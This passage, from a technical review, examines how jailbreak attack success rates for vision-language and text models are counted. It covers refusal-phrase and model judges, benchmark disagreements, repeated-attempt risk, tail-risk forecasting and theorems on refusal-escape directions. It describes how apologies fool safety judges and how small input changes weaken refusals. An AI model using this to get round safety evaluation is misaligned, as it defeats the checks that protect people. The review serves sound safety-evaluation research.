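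A similar design could address over-refusal by training the model to unlearn refusals of harmless requests that contain the misleading wording, while keeping its refusals of harmful requests that lack that wording. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to unlearn harmful behaviour, and left the link between wording and harm in their data.

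## How attack success is counted

Chen and colleagues' RMU model has an attack success rate of 1.29% if irrelevant replies count as safe, and about 95% if only refusals do. Most counting decisions matter less than that one, but every published rate depends on several. For text-only models, *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the prompts, the settings for generating responses, and the judge. Rates also depend on the attack, the number of responses per input, and the rule for combining those responses.

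### From responses to a percentage

The choice of test set alone can change the attack success rate by tens of percentage points. Guo and colleagues tested one vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, on four test sets. Attacks succeeded 15.41% of the time on VLSafe (which pairs harmful requests with ordinary photographs), 50.2% on FigStep, 66.41% on MM-SafetyBench and 75.00% on VLGuard.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the benchmark. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B did 31.5 points worse than the Mistral version on VLSafe but 3.9 points better on MM-SafetyBench.

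Some test items are also barely harmful. Guo and colleagues looked at VLGuard requests that Llama 3.1 had labelled safe, and judged that the two examples they published carried minimal real risk. A model that answers such requests gets a higher attack success rate without doing anything dangerous.

Huang and colleagues report in full how they generate and label responses. The model always takes the most likely next token and writes at most 512 tokens, and a version of Mistral-7B trained for the purpose labels its answers. The length limit matters because it can cut off an answer before the harmful part or before a closing refusal.

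With several responses per input, researchers can average over all of them or count an input as broken if any response is harmful. For $N$ inputs with $n$ responses each, where $h_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge labels response $j$ to input $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise,

$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{ij}, \qquad R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} h_{ij}$$

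Suppose a model gives five responses to each of 100 requests, and ten of the 500 responses are harmful. The average rate is 2%, however those ten are distributed. The "any" rate, which is the share of requests that get at least one harmful response, is 10% if the ten belong to different requests but 2% if they all belong to two requests. The attacker could get harmful help with five times as many requests in the first case as in the second.

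The fine-tuning studies combine these choices differently:

| Study | Judge | Responses per input | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | List of refusal phrases | One, at temperature 0 | Share of inputs |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, shown only the response | Five | Average over responses |
| *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* | Toxicity classifier | Three runs, at temperature 1 | Average over runs |
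| Chen and colleagues, main attack test | Refusal check, then a relevance check by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Three, one per rewording | Share of inputs with any success |

With few responses per input, an estimate for a single request is also very noisy, as Xu and colleagues' repeated sampling showed.

### One set of pictures, three rates

Three groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, before any safety training, on the 442 harmful images in VLGuard's test set. Zong and colleagues report an attack success rate of 72.62%, Guo and colleagues 90.05%, and Chen and colleagues 64.25%. The model and images are nominally the same, so the gaps must come from how each group ran the model or judged its answers.

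The percentages are easier to compare when converted into numbers of responses. The row for Guo and colleagues is based on the assumption that they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Responses to 442 harmful images | Refusals | Irrelevant replies | Counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | 121 | Not separated | 321 | 72.62% |
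| Guo and colleagues | 44 | Not separated | 398 | 90.05% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 | 133 | 284 | 64.25% |

Chen and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate but found the fewest refusals. Zong and colleagues count any response other than a refusal as a success. Under that rule, Chen and colleagues' rate would be 94.34%, the highest of the three. Their relevance check removed 133 responses from the success count, which lowered the rate by 30 percentage points.

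Chen and colleagues' figure is therefore low because of the judge, but that does not explain why the same model refused 121 times in one study and 25 times in another. Zong and colleagues used temperature 0 and the model's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Changing the system prompt, the generation settings or the method of recognising refusals could change the count.

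The gap between the figures from Zong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues is harder to explain. Guo and colleagues report both, 90.05% in their own results and 72.62% in a table copied from the VLGuard paper, without commenting on the difference. On VLGuard's other harmful test, which pairs harmless pictures with harmful instructions, both groups report 87.46%. This suggests that they used the same model and much the same counting rule, and that the gap comes from something specific to the harmful pictures.

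Different lists of refusal phrases may explain part of the gap. If one list included words that models tend to use when describing an offensive picture, such as "inappropriate" for a meme, it would count some descriptions as refusals. That would lower the attack success rate on harmful pictures but not on FigStep. Zong and colleagues report the higher rate on FigStep, however, so a list that was simply longer or shorter cannot explain both differences. The prompts probably differed as well.

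All three groups used the same pictures, so these differences are not sampling error in the usual sense. A reader who compared the 64.25% from one paper with a defended model's rate from another could find a 26-point difference even if the defence had no effect.

### Refusal phrases and apologies

Guo and colleagues also compared two judges on the same responses, a refusal-phrase rule and Llama Guard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

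$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label "harmful". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

Two judges can agree often by chance. If each independently labels 90 of 100 responses harmful, they will agree on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. Judges who agree on 82 of those responses therefore have a kappa of zero.

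Across the models and datasets that Guo and colleagues tested, kappa was mostly close to zero or negative. A success under the phrase rule was almost no help in predicting whether Llama Guard would also record one. Kappa doesn't show which judge is right. It can also be low when nearly all responses get the same label, so readers also need the raw agreement to interpret it.

Zong and colleagues found that their two judges gave very similar overall rates. For one attack, the phrase rule gave 13.08% and Llama Guard gave 13.15%. But matching totals are weak evidence that two judges are flagging the same responses. At these rates, two unrelated judges would agree on only 77% of individual responses and still give almost the same total.

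The judges can disagree because a phrase rule detects refusals, while Llama Guard compares the content with a fixed set of harm categories. An irrelevant reply counts as a successful attack under the phrase rule, but Llama Guard classifies it as safe. Guo and colleagues add that some MM-SafetyBench requests fall outside Llama Guard's categories, so it may also classify a full answer to one of them as safe.

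Phrase rules can also miss refusals. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used text-only models to screen requests and gave them a written caption of each picture. For harmful instructions about harmless pictures, adding the captions raised Qwen2.5-14B's measured attack success rate from 11.1% to 79.9%. When they read the responses, they found that the model often refused in words not on the standard list, so much of the increase may be refusals counted as successful attacks.

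The opposite error is easy to produce on purpose. Guo and colleagues' instruction to answer and then apologise made three models seem to refuse harmless questions. It also cut their measured attack success rates on FigStep almost to zero, because the phrase rule counted the apologies as successful defences.

InternVL2 had still been answering the harmless questions, so it presumably kept answering harmful requests too, although the phrase rule cannot confirm this. Any training that makes a model apologise more often could lower its measured attack success rate in the same way. For VLGuard training, people clearly preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful inputs, which is better evidence of real refusals than the phrase rule provides.

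### Model judges against people

Judging responses with a language model instead of a phrase list avoids the crudest mistakes. Developers of such judges usually report high agreement with human raters, but they mostly measure it on ordinary responses rather than on those that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, tests four model judges on responses from attacks.

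The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard text benchmark, and sent them without images to four open-weight models, either plainly or through one of four attack methods. Hired raters scored 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail could still count as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings and agreed with the raters' harmful-or-harmless verdict 95% of the time.

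On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests, and 58% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

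These figures apply only to hard cases. The researchers first ran all the responses through a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and people rated only those it had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, so the four judges would have scored far higher on a complete set of responses.

The first judge flagged 6,642 responses as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The other 78% were false positives. The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437 count, but it has swapped the two percentages.

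One reason is that the pool includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. Such an attack gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough under the "any" rule. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ harmless responses is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 3\%$, this is 14% for five responses and 46% for twenty. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore appear jailbroken on almost half the requests if researchers sampled twenty responses to each.

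The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with thousands of tries had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Even with more judges, the average score still had no clear relationship with the human ratings. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Their errors overlapped heavily, and one of the four judges was right on only 17% of the responses that the other three all got wrong.

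Dropping difficult requests helped more, raising average accuracy to 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. But the researchers chose those requests using the same human labels, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. A test restricted to easily judged harms also gives no information about other harms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also summarises several studies from 2025 that help explain such errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology to the start of an answer could shift model judges' preferences by up to 98%, so model judges share the weakness that Guo and colleagues exposed in phrase rules. Panfilov and colleagues described models that write harmful-sounding but deceptive answers, which safety classifiers count as successful attacks. Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence is less reliable on jailbreaks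 and on responses from unfamiliar models.

### What judge error does to a low rate

A judge can be accurate overall and still give a badly wrong rate when harmful responses are rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and that the judge labels 90% of harmful responses and 97% of harmless ones correctly. The numbers are invented, but a judge this good would be better than many in use. The observed rate $q$ is

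$$q = 0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.03 = 0.0387$$

or 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate. In 10,000 responses, the judge would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real, even though 97% of its labels were correct.

False alarms also make good defences hard to tell apart. If a second model gave harmful responses 0.1% of the time, a tenth as often as the first, the same judge would give a measured rate of 3.09%. A test of 500 inputs could not reliably distinguish that from the first model's 3.87%. The distortion is proportionally much smaller at high rates, where a true rate of 50% would appear as 46.5%.

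With $a$ for the share of harmful responses that the judge labels correctly and $b$ for the share of harmless ones, one can work back to the true rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.0387 - 0.03)/0.87 = 1\%$. Multiplying the measured rate by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, gives 0.9%, because this removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed.

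Either correction needs accurate estimates of the judge's error rates, and when the attack success rate is near zero, a small mistake in those estimates changes the result a lot. If someone estimated the judge's accuracy on harmless responses at 96.5% instead of 97%, the formula would return 0.43%, and at 96% it would return a negative number. A claim of a 1% rate therefore means little unless someone has checked many harmless responses by hand.

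Safety fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so it may also change how often the judge is wrong. Llama Guard 4, for example, missed a larger share of the harmful replies from Balaji and colleagues' unlearned models than of harmful replies overall. If a judge catches half of a model's harmful replies before training and a quarter of them afterwards, the measured attack success rate will fall from 20% to 10% even if the true rate stays at 40%.

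To rule this out, people would have to label random samples of responses from before and after training, including responses that the judge had marked as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not cover fine-tuned defences or images, and it has no human labels for responses that the first judge had marked as safe.

### VLGuard training in a shared benchmark

Testing everything with the same requests and judge removes some of these problems. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *OmniSafeBench-MM* for this purpose, with 13 attacks, 15 defences and requests in 50 categories of harm. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL.

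Their counting rule is stricter than most. Each response gets a score for harmfulness ($H$, from 1 to 10), for how far it does what the user asked ($A$, from 1 to 5) and for detail ($D$, from 1 to 5). An attack succeeds only if all three reach 3:

$$\text{success} = \mathbb{1}\{H \ge 3,\; A \ge 3,\; D \ge 3\}$$

A harmful but vague answer therefore counts as a failed attack. On MiniGPT-4, the model that Xu and colleagues used, five optimised attacks succeeded between 15.40% and 62.93% of the time. Jia and colleagues attribute these low rates mainly to vague answers, since the average detail score was below 3 for every attack. They acknowledge that the vagueness could come from leftover safety training or from a weak model's inability to be specific, but the rule counts the attack as failed in either case.

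The wording of the requests also affected how often attacks succeeded, though it is unclear which wording was most effective. According to the paper's text, it was direct instructions, but according to a figure caption, it was requests for advice.

Only one of the 15 defences, VLGuard training, is safety fine-tuning. The 15 do not include preference optimisation, adversarial training, unlearning or Xu and colleagues' loss. Jia and colleagues tested VLGuard training on LLaVA-1.5 against four attacks.

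| Attack success on LLaVA-1.5 (%) | No defence | After VLGuard training |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 15.47 | 0.00 |
| HIMRD | 20.20 | 1.20 |
| MML | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| CS-DJ | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The training nearly eliminated the two attacks that worked on the original model. The other two, MML and CS-DJ, had hardly worked before training, so they give no evidence about the defence. Both work better on other models, with MML succeeding 50.67% of the time on Gemini 2.5 and CS-DJ 38.07% on Qwen3-VL. LLaVA-1.5 may be unable to follow such complicated inputs. If so, its low rates reflect limited ability, and a developer could not use them to judge whether VLGuard training would protect a newer model.

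Jia and colleagues suggest, based on the rise on MML, that safety fine-tuning can create new weaknesses. The numbers are too small to support this. The percentages fit a test of 1,500 inputs, which would mean successes rose from 10 to 17, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 0.93% and 1.73%, which would mean 14 and 26 successes and would be somewhat stronger evidence, though still not clear.

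The benchmark also doesn't compare fine-tuning directly with most of the alternatives. The main results for the 13 defences that filter inputs or outputs come from GPT-4o, which outsiders cannot fine-tune in the same way. The only other defence in the LLaVA-1.5 comparison is CoCa, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. CoCa reduced HIMRD's success rate to 0.33%, slightly lower than the rate after VLGuard training.

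Jia and colleagues' starting figure of 15.47% for FigStep adds to an already wide range. For LLaVA-1.5 without a defence, Zong and colleagues report 90.4% on this kind of picture, Yang, Yang and colleagues 78.4%, Guo and colleagues 65.6%, Chen and colleagues 62% and Lu and colleagues 36%. Jia and colleagues used their own requests and a stricter rule, so their figure was likely to differ.

The rates after VLGuard training vary much less. They are zero in four of the five studies that measured them and 8.8% in the other. The same training therefore lowers measured attack success by 90 percentage points in one paper and by 15 in another. For this attack, the size of the drop depends mostly on how each group measured the undefended model.

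## What a low average rate says about repeated attempts

An attack success rate, even when judged accurately, is an average over many inputs. An attacker can send the same request repeatedly and needs only one success. How often this works depends on how jailbreak probabilities vary between inputs, which cannot be determined from the average.

### One request, many tries

Suppose an input has jailbreak probability $p$ and the model samples a fresh response each time. One response is harmless with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent responses are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

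$$R_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after about 700 tries and 95% after about 3,000.

The same formula applies to ordinary use of a popular model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is again only 63%, because some days have several and others none. Their footnote treats the expected number and this probability as equal, which is roughly right only when both are small.

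The formula assumes that the input and the sampling settings stay the same. At temperature 0 the model repeats its answer, so resending the same request doesn't help. If the attacker changes the request each time, each version has its own probability of success $p_i$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

### The same average, different risks

After Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful responses to ordinary harmful requests about 19% of the time. If every input has a jailbreak probability of 0.19, at least one of ten tries will succeed on about 88% of inputs. If instead 19% of inputs always succeed and the rest never do, ten tries will succeed on only 19% of inputs, the same as one try.

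These are the two extremes. For $N$ inputs with average jailbreak probability $\bar p$,

$$\bar p \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The chance of at least one success cannot fall below the lower limit because extra tries cannot undo a success. For a given average rate, it reaches the upper limit when every input has the same success rate per try, because extra tries add little for inputs that already succeed often. The table shows two cases between these limits.

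| Inputs broken (%), average of 19% in each row | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input succeeds 19% of the time | 19 | 88 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| Half succeed 38% of the time, half never | 19 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 in 11 always succeed, the rest 1% of the time | 19 | 26 | 70 | over 99.9 |
| 19% always succeed, the rest never | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The last two rows look almost the same after one attempt but very different after a thousand, because the apparently safe inputs have a jailbreak probability of 1% in one row and zero in the other.

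Before the defence, Xu and colleagues found between 0 and 40 harmful responses in 40 tries per request, so the risk varied widely between requests. A single try succeeded only about half the time, but 40 tries produced at least one harmful response for 99% of the requests, all but 11 of about 965.

They did not report how much the failure rate varied across inputs after fine-tuning. With an average of 19.07%, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries could be anywhere from 19% to 88%. They sampled five responses per input, so they could also have reported the share of inputs that failed at least once in five tries, which must be between 19% and 65%.

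Their loss may even favour the more dangerous arrangement. It averages the squared predictions, and an average of squares equals the squared mean plus the variance:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D} j_X^2 = \bar j^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(j_X)$$

For a given mean $\bar j$, the loss is lowest when all predictions are equal. Predicting 0.19 for every input gives a loss of 0.036, while predicting 1 for 19% of inputs and 0 for the rest gives a loss of 0.19. Training also lowers the mean, which helps against repeated attempts, so the net effect depends on both the lower mean and any change in how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is unknown whether the probabilities on MiniGPT-4 became more even.

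### What zero failures can rule out

An input that never fails in testing can still have a substantial jailbreak probability. If $n$ sampled responses are all harmless, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 40 attempts produce no harmful responses, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a harmful response is 7.2% per attempt. At that probability, ten more independent attempts would have a 53% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

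| Harmless responses in a row | Upper limit on $p$ | Chance of harm in 10 more tries, at that limit | In 1,000 more tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |

If all $n$ samples of an input are harmless, then at the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate, the chance of at least one harmful response in $k$ more tries is $1-0.05^{k/n}$, which depends only on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. To keep this chance below 5%, a tester needs about 58 harmless samples for every try the attacker might make, or about 58,000 samples of one input for an attacker with 1,000 tries.

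The 7% figure is an upper limit, and many of Xu and colleagues' 11 clean requests may be far safer than that. Pooling their 440 responses to get a tighter limit would be a mistake, because the requests were selected for having no failures. Among requests with a true failure probability of 5%, about 13% would produce no failures in 40 tries.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches half, the limit for 40 clean responses doubles to about 14%.

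A clean result across many inputs puts an upper limit only on the average failure rate. That limit is 0.6% for Zong and colleagues' 500 FigStep pictures, so a model could still fail every time on a few pictures in a thousand.

### Measuring rare failures directly

Angell and colleagues tested five text models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak technique. They compared one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A fine-tuned judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

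| Requests with at least one harmful answer (%) | One most-likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same rate for single answers but differ by ten points after 10,000 samples, so a test with one answer per request could not have shown this difference.

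The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's rate of 17.9% limits this worry somewhat, because it implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. Error rates may differ between models, though, so people would need to check the flagged answers before relying on the exact figures.

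Sampling 10,000 answers per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They shift the target model's hidden states to create an unsafe version $Q$ that gives harmful answers more often, sample from $Q$, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $P(y_i)$ and $Q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to answer $y_i$, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls it harmful. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the target gives it 0.01% of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 50 times, which gives the correct estimate of 0.01%, whereas 500 samples from the target would usually contain none.

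The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. At probabilities near 0.01%, however, the ordinary estimates are noisy, because 10,000 samples contain about one harmful answer on average and none about 37% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, could change its jailbreak probability by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the same request worded differently.

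### Forecasting the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures among many requests from a much smaller sample. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, then removed queries that already contained the answer.

Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it, instead of sampling full responses. This takes a single pass through the model and gives exact values even for tiny probabilities, but it misses every other way the model could give the same information.

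The forecast uses the fact that the highest values in large samples often follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the share $S$ of queries above a given score satisfies

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend the line. The highest score expected among $n$ queries is the one with $S = 1/n$, which gives $\psi = -(\log n + b)/a$. (The paper prints the sign of $b$ the other way round in this last step.)

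For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the assumed pattern it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, although a test of 1,000 queries would have shown nothing above 0.01%.

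Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

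A smaller experiment used sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which counted as harmful if they contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one specified harmful output when each query gets one response, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces such an output. With enough queries, this chance can be high even when each $p_i$ is low.

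All of this assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and an attacker who searches for a weakness may find an input far riskier than the pattern predicts.

### A theorem about behaviour that remains

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that an attacker who keeps searching can always succeed unless training removes a harmful behaviour entirely. They write in the abstract that for any behaviour with a non-zero probability, some prompt can trigger it, but their theorem needs stronger assumptions.

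It treats the language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The component $P_-$ must have an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every possible prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, meaning that for each further sentence drawn from $P_-$, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ must exceed $\beta$ on average.

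A prompt $s$ changes the weight of the bad component from $\alpha$ to

$$w(s) = \frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$ moves this weight towards 1, however small $\alpha$ was. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt with a length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

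If $\alpha$ is about two in a billion, $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making $\alpha$ a million times smaller raises the result only to 3.8, so four sentences are enough. If the assumptions hold, reducing the bad component's weight gives very little protection unless the weight reaches zero.

Those numbers are consistent with values that Wolf and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama 2 models. They could not extract the true components, so they used a version of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. Prompts drawn from this fine-tuned model made the original chat model behave badly within a few sentences, and a standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness, rather than help with dangerous tasks.

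The most serious objection is that a non-zero probability of harm does not guarantee that a bad component exists. If each sentence a model writes has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, no prompt can raise that chance. The model also has no component with a fixed weight that stays clearly harmful, because runs of harmful sentences become less likely as they get longer. An attacker who sampled a thousand sentences would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one, so a model can be vulnerable to repeated attempts even when no prompt makes harm more likely.

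Real models respond to context, so the mixture is a more plausible description of them than of this imaginary model. But safety training might produce a model whose bad component starts to refuse after some prompts, and the theorem would not apply to such a model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is only one way to describe a model, and that their result concerns the next sentence rather than a whole answer. The theorem also covers only the model itself, with fixed parameters, so it does not rule out protection from a separate filter.

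### Changes that weaken refusal but keep the meaning

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026), Chen, Liu and Cao look for the weakness in how a model computes its answer. They ask whether a small change to a harmful input can move the model towards answering without changing the harmful meaning the model detects. They call such changes refusal-escape directions.

They work with the vectors that represent the input, which can change continuously, rather than with words. Let $G$ be the direction in which a small input change most strongly moves the model from refusal towards answering, and let $U$ contain the directions that affect its interpretation of harm. The escape direction is what remains of $G$ after removing the part that lies in $U$:

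$$R = G - \mathrm{proj}_U(G)$$

If $R$ is not zero, an attacker can use small changes to weaken the refusal without changing the model's estimate of how harmful the input is, which is impossible when $R$ is zero.

Chen, Liu and Cao split $R$ exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. Training generally cannot remove some of these contributions, such as those from the normalisation steps, by adjusting those steps alone. They would have to be cancelled by the attention and feed-forward layers, which also produce the model's answers to harmless requests.

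By the main theorem, exact cancellation can conflict with those answers. The theorem assumes that the relevant functions are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two such functions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region around it. What the layers do to cancel $R$ near harmful inputs therefore also determines what they do near harmless ones. If the answers to harmless inputs require something different, no parameter setting can achieve both.

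The paper does not prove that the two demands differ in every model, and it acknowledges that making $R$ small may be enough in practice. The theorem gives no lower limit on how small $R$ can be. For example, the function $1/(1+e^{-20x})$ is real-analytic, yet it is within a hundred-millionth of 0 for all $x$ below −1 and equally close to 1 for all $x$ above 1. A model could in principle come just as close to meeting both demands without meeting either exactly.

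The experiments used five text models and five known attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Along a straight path from the refused prompt to the successful one, almost all of the local shift towards answering lay along $R$. The set-up partly guarantees this result, because Chen, Liu and Cao defined $U$ from the original prompt and gave it no component at newly added token positions. If an attack only adds tokens, the whole shift counts as escape by definition. They did not test whether reducing $R$ makes jailbreaks less successful. If it did, that would be better evidence that these directions are the cause.

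### What carries over to images

The forecasts, the theorems and the measurements by Angell and colleagues all concern text models. But the repeated-attempt formula and the limits for zero failures apply unchanged to images, as long as the picture, the request and the sampling settings stay fixed.

The forecasting method would need a new test for vision-language models. Researchers could compute the same probabilities, but they would first have to decide which pictures to sample as well as which requests. Forty samples per input would also be too few, because they can give an estimate of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite score to fit. Optimised images are also a problem, because an attacker who adjusts the pixels is not drawing at random from a fixed set of pictures.

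Wolf and colleagues' argument does not transfer directly to harmful images, because it depends on how probable the prompt is under each component, and most vision-language models assign probabilities to text but not to images. The theorem could still apply to the text the user types.

Chen, Liu and Cao's analysis may fit images better than text. A typed prompt can only be changed by replacing one token with another, while small pixel changes can move the image vectors almost continuously. But an attacker can reach only vectors that the encoder produces from some image, so finding an escape direction among the vectors does not prove that a matching image exists. SafeMLLM already trains against such changes by searching among vectors placed where an image would go. Measuring the escape directions before and after this training would test whether it reduces them, including those that real images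 can reach.

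## Harms that the success rate does not measure

The calculations for repeated attempts treat every harmful response as equally bad, so an insulting slogan counts as much as working instructions for a chemical weapon. The count can also miss harm that arises only when a harmless question is combined with a harmless picture, and harm that a model does by clicking or deleting rather than by writing. Better labels would let developers address some of these problems in training with the loss functions they already use, but others need a different unit of measurement.

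### Frequency and severity

Suppose two models receive the same 1,000 harmful requests, and someone scores each harmful response for the damage it could do. The expected harm per request is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = p\,\bar s$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are harmful and $\bar s$ is the average severity of those responses. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Harmful responses | Attack success rate | Average severity | Expected harm per request |
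|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 10 | 1% | 30 | 0.30 |

Model B's jailbreak success rate is a fifth of model A's, but its expected harm is three times as high. Model B has the higher expected harm whenever its failures are more than five times as severe as model A's.

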